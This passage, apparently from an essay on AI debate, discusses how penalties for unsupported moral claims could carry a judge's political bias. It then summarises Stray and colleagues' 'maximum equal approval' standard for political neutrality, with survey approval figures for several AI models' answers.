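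Penalizing moral claims that the judge finds unsupported fits the purpose of debate better than penalizing wording, but it could replace the detector's skew with the judge's political views. Suppose one debater makes three appeals to care in ten passages, the other makes three appeals to loyalty in ten, and each challenges all of the other's claims. If the judge finds one care claim and two loyalty claims unsupported, the debaters lose 0.02 and 0.04 respectively at λ = 0.2. The gap is fair if the loyalty claims really had less support, but not if the judge just finds care more convincing. On a question of value, there may be no agreed way to tell which happened.

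Opponents would also have a reason to challenge everything if training rewarded attack, as it did for the critics in Kenton and colleagues' work. Reducing a debater's reward for each failed challenge would discourage this, but it would also deter reasonable challenges before an unsympathetic judge. Under the original rules of debate, exposing an unsupported claim should already win the round. An extra penalty for making such a claim is useful only if judges fail to apply that rule, and those judges may not apply the penalty reliably either.

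### Maximum equal approval

These measures do not define politically neutral treatment. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side of a controversial question should agree that an answer fairly includes their view, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral system should persuade nobody, because such a system would have to hide good arguments. A heavy penalty on all moral language could also hide good arguments.

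Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn this into a procedure. It discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the remaining answers, it chooses the one with the smallest difference between the two sides' approval.

The team had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 contested issues, such as abortion and gun control. The table shows their average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

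| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers had nearly equal approval from both sides, but on average both sides preferred the two-paragraph answers. This shows why the procedure considers the level of approval as well as the balance. The two-paragraph answer best met the standard on 12 of the 20 issues. Its approval varied by issue, and on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower than for an answer that took their side.

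A debate designer could produce transcripts under several versions of a penalty and ask people on both sides whether each transcript represents their view fairly. Because this would test the finished debate rather than the detector, it could reveal that one side had lost its best arguments through rewording, even if the detector's error rates were equal for both sides. However, Stray and colleagues tested single answers, and readers may judge a debate between two advocates differently.

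The result also depends on which sides count. Customers and shareholders might both approve of a debate about the water company that ignores the workers who could lose their jobs. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing sides by population. With four sides, any like-minded group with at least a quarter of the population is guaranteed representation. But someone still has to choose the number of sides, and the group most affected may be too small to be guaranteed representation.

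Equal approval can also favor the status quo when one side has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that the standard gives a minority the same weight as a majority, and that people often dispute which side is more powerful. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, so designers can only approximate it.

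A more serious objection for AI debate is that both sides can approve of an answer that isn't accurate. If tests show that the company's pipes released the lead but half the town refuses to believe it, a vague account might win more equal approval than an accurate one. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push answers toward accuracy, but they leave this for future research. They also limited their study to questions of value. The standard is therefore better for judging whether a debate is fair about who should pay than for determining where the lead came from.
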